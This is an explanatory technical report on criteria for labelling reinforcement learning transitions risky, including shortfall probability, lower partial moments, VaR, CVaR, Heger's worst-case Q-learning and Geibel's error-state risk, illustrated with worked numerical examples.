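# Shortfall risk and other criteria for calling a reinforcement learning transition risky

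## Transitions, rewards and what a risk label is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to control something by acting on it and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible on average. Such an agent may act in ways that occasionally lead to disaster if the usual rewards are high enough. Engineers who want to use these agents to run turbines, drive cars or choose medical treatments have therefore looked for rules that identify dangerous steps. Such a rule is called a risk criterion, and the mark it gives a step, either yes/no or graded, is called a risk label.

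Researchers have not settled on one criterion for calling a transition risky. A transition may count as risky because its reward falls below a threshold (the gap is the shortfall), because it leads towards a state that the designer has forbidden, because its worst outcome is very bad, or because its outcomes vary widely. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the literature on safe reinforcement learning. The criteria share a mathematical setting, the Markov decision process.

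### A robot with a battery

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the setting with a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The agent chooses actions based only on whether the charge is high or low, so there are two states. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also drive home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward for that step is −3, and the charge returns to high.

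The textbook leaves the probabilities and can counts as symbols. The figures below are illustrative, with every search assumed to bring in exactly two cans unless the battery runs flat.

| Charge | Action | Next charge | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.9 | 2 |
| low | search | high (after rescue) | 0.1 | −3 |
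| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

Each row describes a possible transition: a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ that link them. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is described. If an old battery ran flat more often than a new one, the state would have to include the battery's age as well as the label "low".

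The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted:

$$G=r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, three steps with rewards of 2, −3 and 2 give a return of 2 − 2.7 + 1.62 = 0.92. In a task with no natural end, a discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. One policy for the robot is to search whatever the charge; a more careful one is to search on high and recharge on low. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can come next:

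$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\,\big[r+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

It is an average: the reward of each possible step plus the discounted value of where the step ends, weighted by probability. For the robot that always searches, it comes to two equations:

$$V(\text{low})=0.9\,[2+0.9\,V(\text{low})]+0.1\,[-3+0.9\,V(\text{high})]$$

$$V(\text{high})=2+0.9\,[0.5\,V(\text{high})+0.5\,V(\text{low})]$$

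Their solution is about 16.5 for a high charge and 15.7 for a low one. The careful policy yields only 13.8 and 12.4.

To find the best policy, one replaces the average over the policy's next action with a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\,\big[r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The best action in each state is the one with the highest $Q^*$. On a low charge, searching scores 15.7, waiting 15.1 and recharging 14.8, so the robot should search, although one such search in ten ends in a rescue. A high enough chance of a flat battery or a large enough penalty would change this. If the other figures in the table stay the same, searching stops being the best choice at a rescue reward of about −6.8, and at −7 recharging is narrowly the best.

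This is a sensible way to decide about soda cans. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, says that expectations suit long-run operation, where ups and downs can safely average out, but asks who would accept a building that meets its safety requirement only on average.

### What a label attaches to

A risk label can apply to a transition, an action, a state or a whole policy, and what counts as risky depends on which of these is being labelled. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) define labels for all four, with industrial plants in mind. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=-1$, the robot's rescue is the only fatal transition in the table. They call an action fatal in a state if it has any positive probability of producing a fatal transition. Searching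 on a low charge is therefore fatal, even on the nine occasions in ten when the robot comes back with two cans.

The reward and next state of an observed transition are known. When the agent chooses an action, several outcomes may still be possible, so the action's label requires a rule for combining them. Hans and colleagues base the label on whether a bad outcome is possible at all. One could also use the probability of the bad outcome, the average outcome or the worst case. A log of past transitions does not determine which rule to use. For example, a hundred low-charge searches would produce about ninety unmarked transitions and ten marked ones, all from the same state and action, and whoever trains a risk predictor on that log has to decide whether "search on low" is dangerous or 10 percent dangerous.

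Labelling a state risky also requires an assumption about how the agent acts there. A robot with a low charge runs no risk if it recharges, because recharging never fails, whereas a car sliding on ice towards a wall has no safe action. A policy's label covers the whole run, so small risks add up. If each low-charge search has a 10 percent chance of ending in a rescue, ten of them lead to at least one rescue with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent.

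Delayed harm makes danger even harder to identify from a single step. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues identified 178 dangerous features of environments, which they call "risk factors", in the 72 papers they examined. For 127 of these, the harm appears in the next reward. For the other 51 it comes later, as when an agent buys a stock that then falls. In that example, a label based on one step's reward will mark the loss but miss the purchase.

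The same study also tried a definition by comparison. It treats a risk as a set of transitions, and calls the set a "domain risk" if, for each transition in it, the same action in the same state could have turned out better. The rescue meets this definition. The set is a "policy risk" if a different action could have turned out better, which is true of nearly everything. Even the robot that recharges when its battery is low has a policy risk, because a lucky search would have turned out better than the trip home. The study leaves policy risks out of its catalogue because every non-trivial problem has them.

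### Where labels come from

The simplest source of a risk label is the reward, which is already available at every step, so the designer only has to choose a threshold. But the same task allows many reward functions, and a threshold is meaningful only for one particular way of writing the reward. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that balances a pole. The designer can give +1 for every step without a failure, or −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With suitable discounting, both versions reward the agent for keeping the pole up as long as possible, but a rule that marks negative rewards finds the failures only in the second version. In the robot example, adding 3 to all the rewards raises every value by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. But the rescue now has a reward of 0, which is above $\tau=-1$, so the rule no longer labels it risky.

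A designer can avoid this by naming the dangerous event directly. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, do so with error states, which count as dangerous whatever their reward. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure rises too far. The return is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate to include a penalty for an explosion in it when human lives are at stake. They also object on practical grounds that a large penalty will generally make the agent avoid the event, but the designer cannot tell from it how probable the event remains. In the robot's case, the figure of −6.8 came from solving the equations for the whole table, and nobody could have worked it out from a statement such as "at most one rescue a month". Naming events does require somebody to think of them beforehand.

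The remaining source is the distribution of outcomes. Over one step, a low-charge search has a mean reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while waiting always gives 1. A criterion that penalises spread can mark the search as risky even if nobody has said that a rescue is unacceptable.

However, returns can have little spread and still be dangerous, because an agent can fail reliably. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, imagines a lottery that costs the player $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and pays $1 otherwise. The result is nearly certain, so he calls the uncertainty very small, but the risk is close to a million dollars. (The standard deviation is still about $99,500, which is small only relative to the loss.) Geibel and Wysotzki found the same problem in a simulated grid world, where a policy that ran to the error states as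 fast as possible had no higher variance than one that ran to the goal.

Many criteria draw on more than one source. For example, the probability that a reward falls below $\tau$ combines a reward threshold, $\tau$, with the distribution of outcomes.

### Chance and ignorance

So far we have assumed that the table is known. In practice the agent usually starts without it and has to learn from the transitions it observes, for example with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates $Q^*$ from experience. The agent then faces epistemic uncertainty, the usual term for a lack of knowledge about the environment, in addition to aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness of the environment itself (Rigter, 2023, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). More data reduces only the epistemic kind.

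Suppose the robot has searched ten times on low charge and its battery has never run flat. This will happen to about one robot in three, and the robot may well estimate that searching is harmless. A thousand more searches would correct that estimate, but the battery would still run flat in, on average, one search in ten.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the example of a hole in the floor. An agent that always moves as it intends is in danger only until it learns where the hole is, but an agent that can slip remains in some danger near the hole however well it knows the floor. Of their 178 risk factors, 90 were dangers that knowledge alone could remove, and the other 88 also involved chance.

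The two kinds of uncertainty call for different criteria, but the term "worst case" is used for both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses it for the worst run that can occur in a known environment and for the worst environment among those the agent still thinks possible. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of a flat battery is between 10 and 30 percent. Over one step, the expected reward for searching is then between 0.5 and 1.5, while waiting always gives 1. An agent that guards against the worst environment will wait, but will search once it learns that the chance is 10 percent. An agent that guards against the worst run considers only the lowest possible reward, −3, and would wait even if the chance were one in a million.

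Rigter points out that the worst-environment approach is neutral towards chance, because it takes the expected value within each environment. Measures of the spread or the bad tail of returns in a known environment account for chance but not for uncertainty about the environment. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that researchers have typically handled the two with separate mechanisms, and applies a utility function to the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Rigter handles both at once by applying a measure of the bad tail to a model whose state includes the agent's beliefs about the environment.

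*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats ignorance as useful for exploration, since it shows where there is something to learn, and chance as what a risk-sensitive application must take into account. One reason to keep the two apart is that a high combined score could mean either that a transition is worth trying once, carefully, or that it should never be tried.

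Some labels depend explicitly on what the agent knows. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), a state is safe if a safety function $g$ is at least $h$ there. The agent does not know $g$, but it has lower bounds on it at some states and assumes that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It certifies a new state only if the bound at a known state, minus $L$ times the distance between the two, is at least $h$. With a bound of 5, $L=2$ and $h=0$, the agent can certify states up to 2.5 units away. A state farther away may also be safe, but the agent has not learned enough to certify it. It may do so later, even if the state itself has not changed.

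### Signs and a confusing word

In reinforcement learning, higher rewards are better, so bad outcomes lie at the left end of the distribution and a threshold is a floor. All formulas from here on use this sign convention. Finance papers often count losses instead. Rockafellar (2018) describes risk as oriented towards losses and utility towards gains, although he adds that the paper by Artzner and colleagues from which he takes his axioms for risk measures used gains. Changing the sign turns a reward below −1 into a loss above 1, and a maximum into a minimum. Finance papers also often state conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst given share of outcomes, at a level of 0.95, which means the worst 5 percent.

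"Return" is also ambiguous. García and Fernández use it for the expected sum of rewards. Sutton and Barto use it for the sum of rewards in a single run, as does the rest of this report. In this second sense, the return varies from run to run and can fall below a target even when its average is well above it.

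## Expected value, worst case and falling short of a target, 1952 to 2002

Two papers published in 1952 gave investors different ways to account for risk. Harry Markowitz weighed a portfolio's average return against its variance. A. D. Roy proposed that investors set a minimum acceptable result and choose the portfolio least likely to fall below it. Reinforcement learning researchers largely ignored risk until 1994, when Matthias Heger proposed a stricter objective that judges a policy by its worst possible run.

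A small example shows how far these rules disagree. An agent can choose between three actions, each with a usual outcome and a bad one:

| Action | Usual outcome | Bad outcome | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 with probability 0.9 | −20 with probability 0.1 | 8.8 |
| B | 6 with probability 0.7 | −2 with probability 0.3 | 3.6 |
| C | 9 with probability 0.99 | −100 with probability 0.01 | 7.91 |

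An agent that maximises expected value takes A. In the formulas below, $X$ is the uncertain result of a choice, either a single reward or a whole return.

### Roy's safety-first rule

Variance became the usual measure of risk in finance, although it counts gains as well as losses. If A's rare outcome were a gain of 44 instead of a loss of 20, the two outcomes would still lie 32 apart and the variance would stay at about 92, but A could no longer produce a loss. García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare, severe losses. They also report that finding the policy with the best mean minus variance is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

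Roy's rule looks only at results below the minimum $\tau$:

$$\min\ P(X<\tau)$$

Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state it with the conditions that the investor must stay within a budget and that the expected final wealth must be at least $\tau$. With $\tau=0$, all three actions meet the condition on the mean, and C is the safest because it falls short only 1% of the time.

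If $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, there is a shortcut. The shortfall probability is then $\Phi\big((\tau-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so the safest choice is the one with the largest ratio

$$\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}$$

With $\tau$ equal to the risk-free interest rate, this is the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of an investment's return per unit of risk.

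The shortcut can rank options badly when their outcomes are lopsided. The ratio is 0.92 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.73 for C, which puts B first and C last. Normal distributions with these means and standard deviations would fall below zero 18, 16 and 23 percent of the time. The actual figures are 10, 30 and 1 percent, so the shortcut reverses the correct order. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's criterion to non-normal returns with a Cornish–Fisher expansion, a formula that corrects the normal approximation for skewness and other features of the distribution's shape.

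The larger weakness is that the probability of a shortfall does not depend on its size. C's probability would still be 0.01 if its bad outcome were −800 instead of −100. The condition on the mean helps somewhat, but it rules C out only if the loss exceeds 891, which makes the mean negative.

Without that condition, the rule can even encourage gambling. Suppose an agent has only two options left, a guaranteed result of −1 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.05 and −1,000 otherwise. With $\tau=0$, the guaranteed result always falls short and the gamble falls short 95 percent of the time, so an agent that minimises shortfall probability will gamble.

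### Adding the size of the shortfall

*Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* traces the later development from Roy's rule to the lower partial moments that Bawa introduced in 1975 and Fishburn in 1977. A lower partial moment averages a power of the shortfall:

$$\mathrm{LPM}_n(\tau)=E\big[\max(0,\tau-X)^n\big]$$

The order $n$ determines how heavily large shortfalls count. Unser (1998) explains in *Lower Partial Moments as Measures of Perceived Risk* that several common measures are special cases. Order 0 is the shortfall probability, if results above $\tau$ count as zero. Order 1 is the mean shortfall, and order 2 is the average squared shortfall. When $\tau$ is the mean of the distribution, order 2 is also called the semivariance.

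With $\tau=0$, the mean shortfall is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for A, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for B and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for C. B is now the best action, although it was the worst by shortfall probability. At order 2, the values are 40 for A, 1.2 for B and 100 for C, so B is still best, but C is now worse than A.

The order determines how one loss of 100 compares with a hundred losses of 1. At order 1 they count the same, and a certain loss of 1 has the same mean shortfall as action C. At order 2 the single large loss counts a hundred times as much as the small ones combined, and at order 0 it counts a hundredth as much. Choosing the order requires a judgement about the application, which data about the payoffs cannot provide.

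None of these measures distinguishes between results above the threshold. A certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 50 both have a mean shortfall of zero. One remedy is to maximise the mean minus a penalty:

$$E[X]-k\,E[\max(0,\tau-X)]$$

At $\tau=0$ the best action is A if the weight $k$ is below 0.89, C if it is between 0.89 and about 10.8, and B if it is higher. The criterion is then an expected value in which each unit of loss counts $1+k$ times. It is still risk-neutral over gains, so however large $k$ is, an agent would give up a certain 50 for an even chance of 0 or 101. Investors who also want to be cautious about gains need a different utility function.

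Sometimes the threshold makes no difference. If one option's shortfall probability is no higher than another's at every threshold, and lower at some threshold, everybody who prefers more to less will prefer it. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and Unser sets out how it relates to lower partial moments. The same comparison with mean shortfall gives second-order dominance, and everybody who is also averse to risk will prefer the dominant option. None of the three actions dominates another in either sense. For each pair, the order by mean shortfall reverses at some point as $\tau$ rises, so the choice depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

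Unser also ran an experiment to see which measure comes closest to people's sense of risk. Participants rated the risk of eight hypothetical stocks with two different means and four shapes of distribution. The stocks had nearly identical variance, so variance could not account for differences in the ratings. Shortfall probability, with the stock's initial price as the threshold, explained the ratings better than any other measure, including those that account for the size of the loss. Participants also gave higher ratings on average when they saw a histogram than when they saw a chart of past prices.

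The experiment measured perceptions, averaged over participants, and nobody had to choose between stocks. The results help explain why a shortfall probability is easy to communicate, but they give no reason to think people are right to attach so little importance to the size of a shortfall.

### Value at risk and CVaR

A designer who cannot name a threshold may still be able to say how rare an outcome has to be before it stops mattering. Value at risk (VaR) starts from such a probability, $\alpha$, and returns a level. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as

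$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup\{t: P(X\ge t)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

This is the highest level that $X$ reaches with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$ it is −20 for A, −2 for B and 9 for C. C's loss does not affect the figure, however large the loss is, because it occurs less than 5 percent of the time.

CVaR averages over the tail instead:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_z\Big(z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\max(0,z-X)]\Big)$$

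The expectation in this formula is the mean shortfall below $z$, and the value at risk is always a suitable $z$. CVaR is therefore closely related to the mean shortfall below $\tau$, except that $z$ depends on the distribution of outcomes, while the designer fixes $\tau$.

For the worst tenth of C's outcomes, $z=9$. The mean shortfall below 9 is 0.01 × 109 = 1.09, so CVaR is 9 − 1.09/0.1 = −1.9. Averaging these outcomes directly also gives −1.9, because −100 accounts for 0.01 of the probability and 9 for the remaining 0.09, and (−1 + 0.81)/0.1 = −1.9.

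Many descriptions of CVaR call it the average of all outcomes at or below the value at risk. Petrik warns that this is wrong for discrete outcomes, and the error can be large. Every outcome of C is at or below its value at risk of 9, so this average is just the ordinary mean, 7.91, which does not reflect the danger.

Economists had meanwhile asked what properties a measure of risk ought to have. Artzner and colleagues proposed a list in 1999 and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. In the sign convention used here, where a higher score $\rho$ is better, the axioms are:

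| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | $\rho(X)\ge\rho(Y)$ if $X\ge Y$ in every case | An option that never pays less cannot score lower |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ | A certain bonus of $c$ raises the score by $c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\lambda X)=\lambda\rho(X)$ for $\lambda\ge 0$ | Doubling every payoff doubles the score |
| Superadditivity | $\rho(X+Y)\ge\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$ | Combining two options does not make them riskier |

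Papers that count losses reverse the inequality in the last row and call the property subadditivity. Petrik lists the expected value, the worst case and CVaR as coherent, but not value at risk.

Value at risk violates the axiom when action C is taken twice. At $\alpha=0.015$ a single C has a value at risk of 9, since its loss has a probability of only 0.01. With two independent tries, the chance of at least one loss is 0.0199, which exceeds 0.015, so the value at risk of the total is 9 − 100 = −91, while the separate scores add up to 18. CVaR at the same level is about −64 for each try and −92 for the total, which satisfies the axiom because the total is no worse than the sum of the separate scores. A long run of an agent consists of many such steps, so a measure that rates every step as safe can badly understate the risk of the whole run.

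Shortfall measures with a fixed threshold are not coherent either, because they fail translation invariance. Adding a constant to every payoff can change which action has the smallest shortfall, just as it changed the label of the robot's rescue. The same constant raises every action's CVaR equally, so it does not change how CVaR ranks the actions.

This is a defect if the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. But if the reward is a company's cash balance, zero is where the company can no longer pay its bills, and a criterion that does not depend on that level leaves out something important. The axioms suit a bank that wants to know how much capital to hold against a position, but they were not meant for setting the level at which an outcome becomes disastrous.

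### Three quantities with similar names

"Shortfall" can refer to any of three quantities with easily confused names. GlobalCapital's trade-press article *Portfolio Optimization* uses "shortfall risk" for the shortfall probability, which is the lower partial moment of order 0. The mean shortfall is the lower partial moment of order 1. In finance, "expected shortfall" usually means CVaR, although it sounds like another name for the mean shortfall.

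The three measures differ clearly for action C. With $\tau=0$, its shortfall probability is 0.01 and its mean shortfall is 1. Its CVaR for the worst tenth is −1.9, which a finance paper that counts losses would report as an expected shortfall of 1.9. This figure does not depend on the threshold. When a shortfall occurs, its average size is 100, the mean shortfall divided by the shortfall probability.

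The shortfall probability has no units, whereas the mean shortfall is in the units of the reward, so a limit of 0.05 on the mean shortfall means something different in dollars than in cents. Utility-based shortfall, a fourth quantity that appeared later in reinforcement learning, requires a utility function.

### Heger's worst-case learner

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned his colleagues that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions, and gave algorithms for the minimax criterion as an alternative. He wrote in terms of costs. For returns, the criterion is

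$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega^\pi} R(\omega)$$

where $\Omega^\pi$ contains all the runs that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(\omega)$ is the return of run $\omega$. Probabilities matter only in so far as they separate possible runs from impossible ones.

Heger argued for this objective with an example of two policies, which García and Fernández reproduce. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy has an expected return of 312.8 and a worst return of 45.8. The second has an expected return of 311.8 and never returns less than that. An agent that maximises expected value would choose the first, risking a return 266 lower for an average gain of 1. Few people would make that trade in an application where a bad run matters. The example favours the objective, though, because the safer policy gives up almost no expected return.

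To find a worst-case policy from experience, Heger modified Q-learning. His version, $\hat Q$-learning, applies the following update after each transition:

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The agent compares its old estimate with the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and keeps the lower of the two. Because an estimate can only fall, it has to start too high.

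For example, suppose all of the can-collecting robot's estimates start at 20, the return from collecting two cans at every step forever with $\gamma=0.9$. The first time the battery runs flat, the estimate for searching on a low charge drops to −3 + 0.9 × 20 = 15. Successful searches never raise this estimate, which drops further as the estimates for a high charge come down and ends at 6.9.

Under the worst-case objective, waiting on a low charge has a value of 10 and recharging has a value of 9.9, so the robot waits. Recharging scores lower because, in the worst case, the first search after every recharge drains the battery to low, though in fact this happens only half the time. From a low charge, a robot that waits forever earns 10, while one that recharges earns 12.4 on average. Neither ever needs a rescue, so the worst-case objective lowers the average return by about a fifth without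 reducing the risk of a flat battery.

The minimax criterion is considerably easier to compute, though. The worst return of a run is the worst combination of an immediate reward and the worst return that can follow it, so an agent can work it out one step at a time, as the Bellman equation does for the expected value. Petrik explains that value at risk and CVaR lack this property. For the two tries of C, working out value at risk step by step gives 18 for the total, but the correct figure is −91.

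In large problems, an agent cannot keep a separate entry for every state, so it has to approximate its value function, for example with a neural network. Heger's *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* analysed how much performance an agent loses by acting on such an approximation, and extended earlier results on expected values to the minimax case.

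### Ignoring what is rare enough

Heger also proposed a milder criterion, the α-value, which leaves out bad returns whose probability is less than $\alpha$. One can write it as

$$m_\alpha=\sup\{m: P(R<m)<\alpha\}$$

At $\alpha=0.005$ all three bad outcomes count, so the α-values are the worst cases, −20 for A, −2 for B and −100 for C, and B is best. At $\alpha=0.05$ C's loss no longer counts, and C is best with 9. At $\alpha=0.2$ A's loss no longer counts either, and A is best with 12. As $\alpha$ increases, the agent's choice moves from the most cautious action to the one with the highest mean.

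The α-value is the same as the value at risk except in ties. At $\alpha=0.1$, A scores 12 by Petrik's formula but −20 by Heger's definition, because a probability of exactly 0.1 is not less than 0.1. Roy's criterion fixes a level and minimises the probability of falling below it. The α-value swaps the two, fixing the probability and maximising the level. Like the shortfall probability, it therefore does not measure how large the losses below that level are. At $\alpha=0.05$, C would rank first even if its rare loss were a million.

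Value at risk is also much harder to optimise than the worst case. The best action may depend on what the agent has already earned, even when the present state is the same. An agent that needs one more good step to reach its level has reason to act differently from one that has already secured it. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) notes that every optimal policy for value at risk may depend on the history in this way. The paper, published thirty years after Heger's proposal, presents what it describes as the first model-free method that provably optimises the value at risk of the return. With a model-free method, the agent does not need to know the transition probabilities.

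### Three actions, five rankings

The following table puts the results for the three actions side by side, with $\tau=0$ for the shortfall measures:

| Criterion | A | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.8 | 3.6 | 7.91 | A |
| Shortfall probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | C |
| Mean shortfall | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | B |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −20 | −2 | −1.9 | C |
| Worst case | −20 | −2 | −100 | B |

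Each of the five criteria ranks the three actions differently. They disagree mainly about B and C. B falls short thirty times as often as C, but C loses fifty times as much when it falls short. Someone who wants to fall short as rarely as possible will choose C, while someone more concerned with the size of the losses will choose B. A has the highest expected value because its larger usual payoff makes up for its losses on average.

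C's lead in CVaR is very narrow. When CVaR is computed over the worst 5 percent of outcomes instead of the worst 10, C's CVaR falls to −12.8, while B's stays at −2. B has the best CVaR for any share below about 9.9 percent, C from there to about 70 percent, and A above that. A report of which action has the best CVaR is therefore incomplete without the share used.

The threshold does the same for the shortfall measures. Moving $\tau$ to −10 or 10 gives:

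| Criterion | A | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall probability, τ = −10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | B |
| Mean shortfall, τ = −10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| Shortfall probability, τ = 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Mean shortfall, τ = 10 | 3 | 6.4 | 2.09 | C |

With a threshold of −10, B never falls short, so it is the least risky by both shortfall measures. With a threshold of 10, B and C always fall short, because even their usual outcomes are below it. A then has the lowest shortfall probability, although it was the riskiest by both measures at −10.

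The shortfall probability is especially sensitive to $\tau$ because it changes in jumps. By this measure, B is the best action at $\tau=-2$, where it never falls short, and the worst at $\tau=-1.9$, where it falls short 30 percent of the time. Its mean shortfall at $\tau=-1.9$ is only 0.03, and B remains the best action by mean shortfall until $\tau$ reaches about 1.4. The mean shortfall is the safer choice when a designer knows only roughly where to set the threshold, because a small error in $\tau$ changes it only slightly.

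### How far likelihood and size should count

Critics of the worst-case criterion usually object that it ignores how likely each outcome is. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) calls it "typically too restrictive" for this kind of reason. García and Fernández agree that it gives weight to severe events that may never happen.

Experiments bear this out. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested $\hat Q$-learning in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and randomness in the agent's movements, and found a pessimism that could do more harm than good. He proposed a compromise in which the agent values the next state at

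$$(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. At $\beta=0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as under $\hat Q$-learning, but it sometimes reached the goal, which the $\hat Q$-learner never did. The minimum is taken over the agent's own next actions rather than over chance outcomes, so the agent in effect guards against its own future mistakes, a different danger from the one Heger had in mind.

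The worst-case criterion can also fail to distinguish between policies. In the grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki used, every policy had the same worst outcome, so the criterion gave no reason to prefer a policy that rarely reached an error state over one that headed straight for it. The same happens wherever a small amount of noise makes the worst event possible under any behaviour, as when a car may crash however slowly it is driven.

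The worst case is also hard to learn from experience. An agent that tries C a hundred times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the loss, and until it does, it will underestimate the danger, like the robot after ten lucky searches. A single loss then changes its worst-case estimate permanently, so the agent can take too much risk before the first loss and too little afterwards. Estimates of shortfall probability and CVaR are also inaccurate when the data contains too few rare events, but they improve as data accumulates.

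The worst case is still the right criterion in some situations. A designer may know which outcomes are possible but have no credible probabilities for them. Or the bad outcome may be so serious that no ordinary reward could compensate for it, and García and Fernández consider the criterion useful when avoiding risk is imperative. In both situations, it helps only if at least one available policy excludes the bad outcome. Action B excludes it here, but has a mean of only 3.6, against 8.8 for A.

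The shortfall probability ignores the size of the shortfall. In the comparison of B and C with $\tau=0$, it ranks a one percent risk of losing 100 as less risky than a thirty percent risk of losing 2. This ranking is wrong for a trader who can absorb a loss of 2 at any time but not a loss of 100. The trader could raise the order of the lower partial moment or lower the threshold to −10. Lowering the threshold is the more direct way to treat losses of 2 as acceptable.

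The size of a shortfall matters less when crossing the threshold is itself the disaster. A company that cannot pay its debts is bankrupt whether it is short by a thousand dollars or a million, so its owners may reasonably care only about the probability of falling short. Roy's criterion works best when the threshold marks a real event such as bankruptcy, but then one may as well define the event directly, without referring to the reward.

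## Error states and the probability of reaching them, from 2001

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering a "fatal state". Geibel and Wysotzki gave a fuller account in a 2005 article and renamed these states error states.

### From a list of states to a probability

The designer begins by listing the error states, a set written $\Phi$. A run ends when it reaches one. It may also end harmlessly, for example at a goal. The risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

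$$\rho^\pi(s)=P(\text{the run reaches a state in }\Phi\mid s_0=s)$$

An error state has a risk of 1, and a harmless end state has a risk of 0. In every other state, the risk depends on what the agent does next.

To learn this probability with ordinary algorithms, Geibel and Wysotzki rewrite it as an expected sum. They add a final state $\eta$, which follows every end state, and a second signal $c$ that runs alongside the reward. The signal is 1 on the step from an error state to $\eta$ and 0 on every other step. A run that hits an error state therefore collects a single 1, and any other run collects only zeros. So the sum of the signals is 1 with probability $\rho^\pi(s)$ and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is

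$$E[c_0+c_1+c_2+\dots\mid s_0=s]=1\cdot\rho^\pi(s)+0\cdot(1-\rho^\pi(s))=\rho^\pi(s)$$

The extra state handles runs that start in an error state. If runs received the signal on entering an error state, a run that started in one would receive no signal, and its risk would be 0.

The sum has no discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error that is certain to happen in ten steps would count as only 0.35.

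Because the risk is an expected sum, it obeys the same kind of equation as the value function. For an action $a$ in a state that is not itself an error state,

$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^\pi(s')$$

Suppose an action enters an error state with probability 0.02 and otherwise leads to a state with a risk of 0.1. The action's risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118. A limit of 0.1 rules the action out, even though its immediate risk is only 0.02 and the state it usually leads to is within the limit. The equation includes the risk of later steps in the risk of earlier ones, so it also accounts for delayed harm that a label based on one step's reward misses.

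The definition works best for tasks that end. Suppose a flat battery is an error state for the can-collecting robot. A robot that always searches will reach it sooner or later, so its risk is 1. But a robot that recharges 999 times out of 1,000 when its charge is low, and searches the other time, also has a risk of 1, because it goes on forever. For long or endless tasks, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting the risk too. At $\gamma=0.9$ and starting from a low charge, the first robot has a discounted risk of 0.47 and the second about 0.0003. Each figure can be read as the probability of running flat before the run stops, if the run has a 10 percent chance of stopping at each step.

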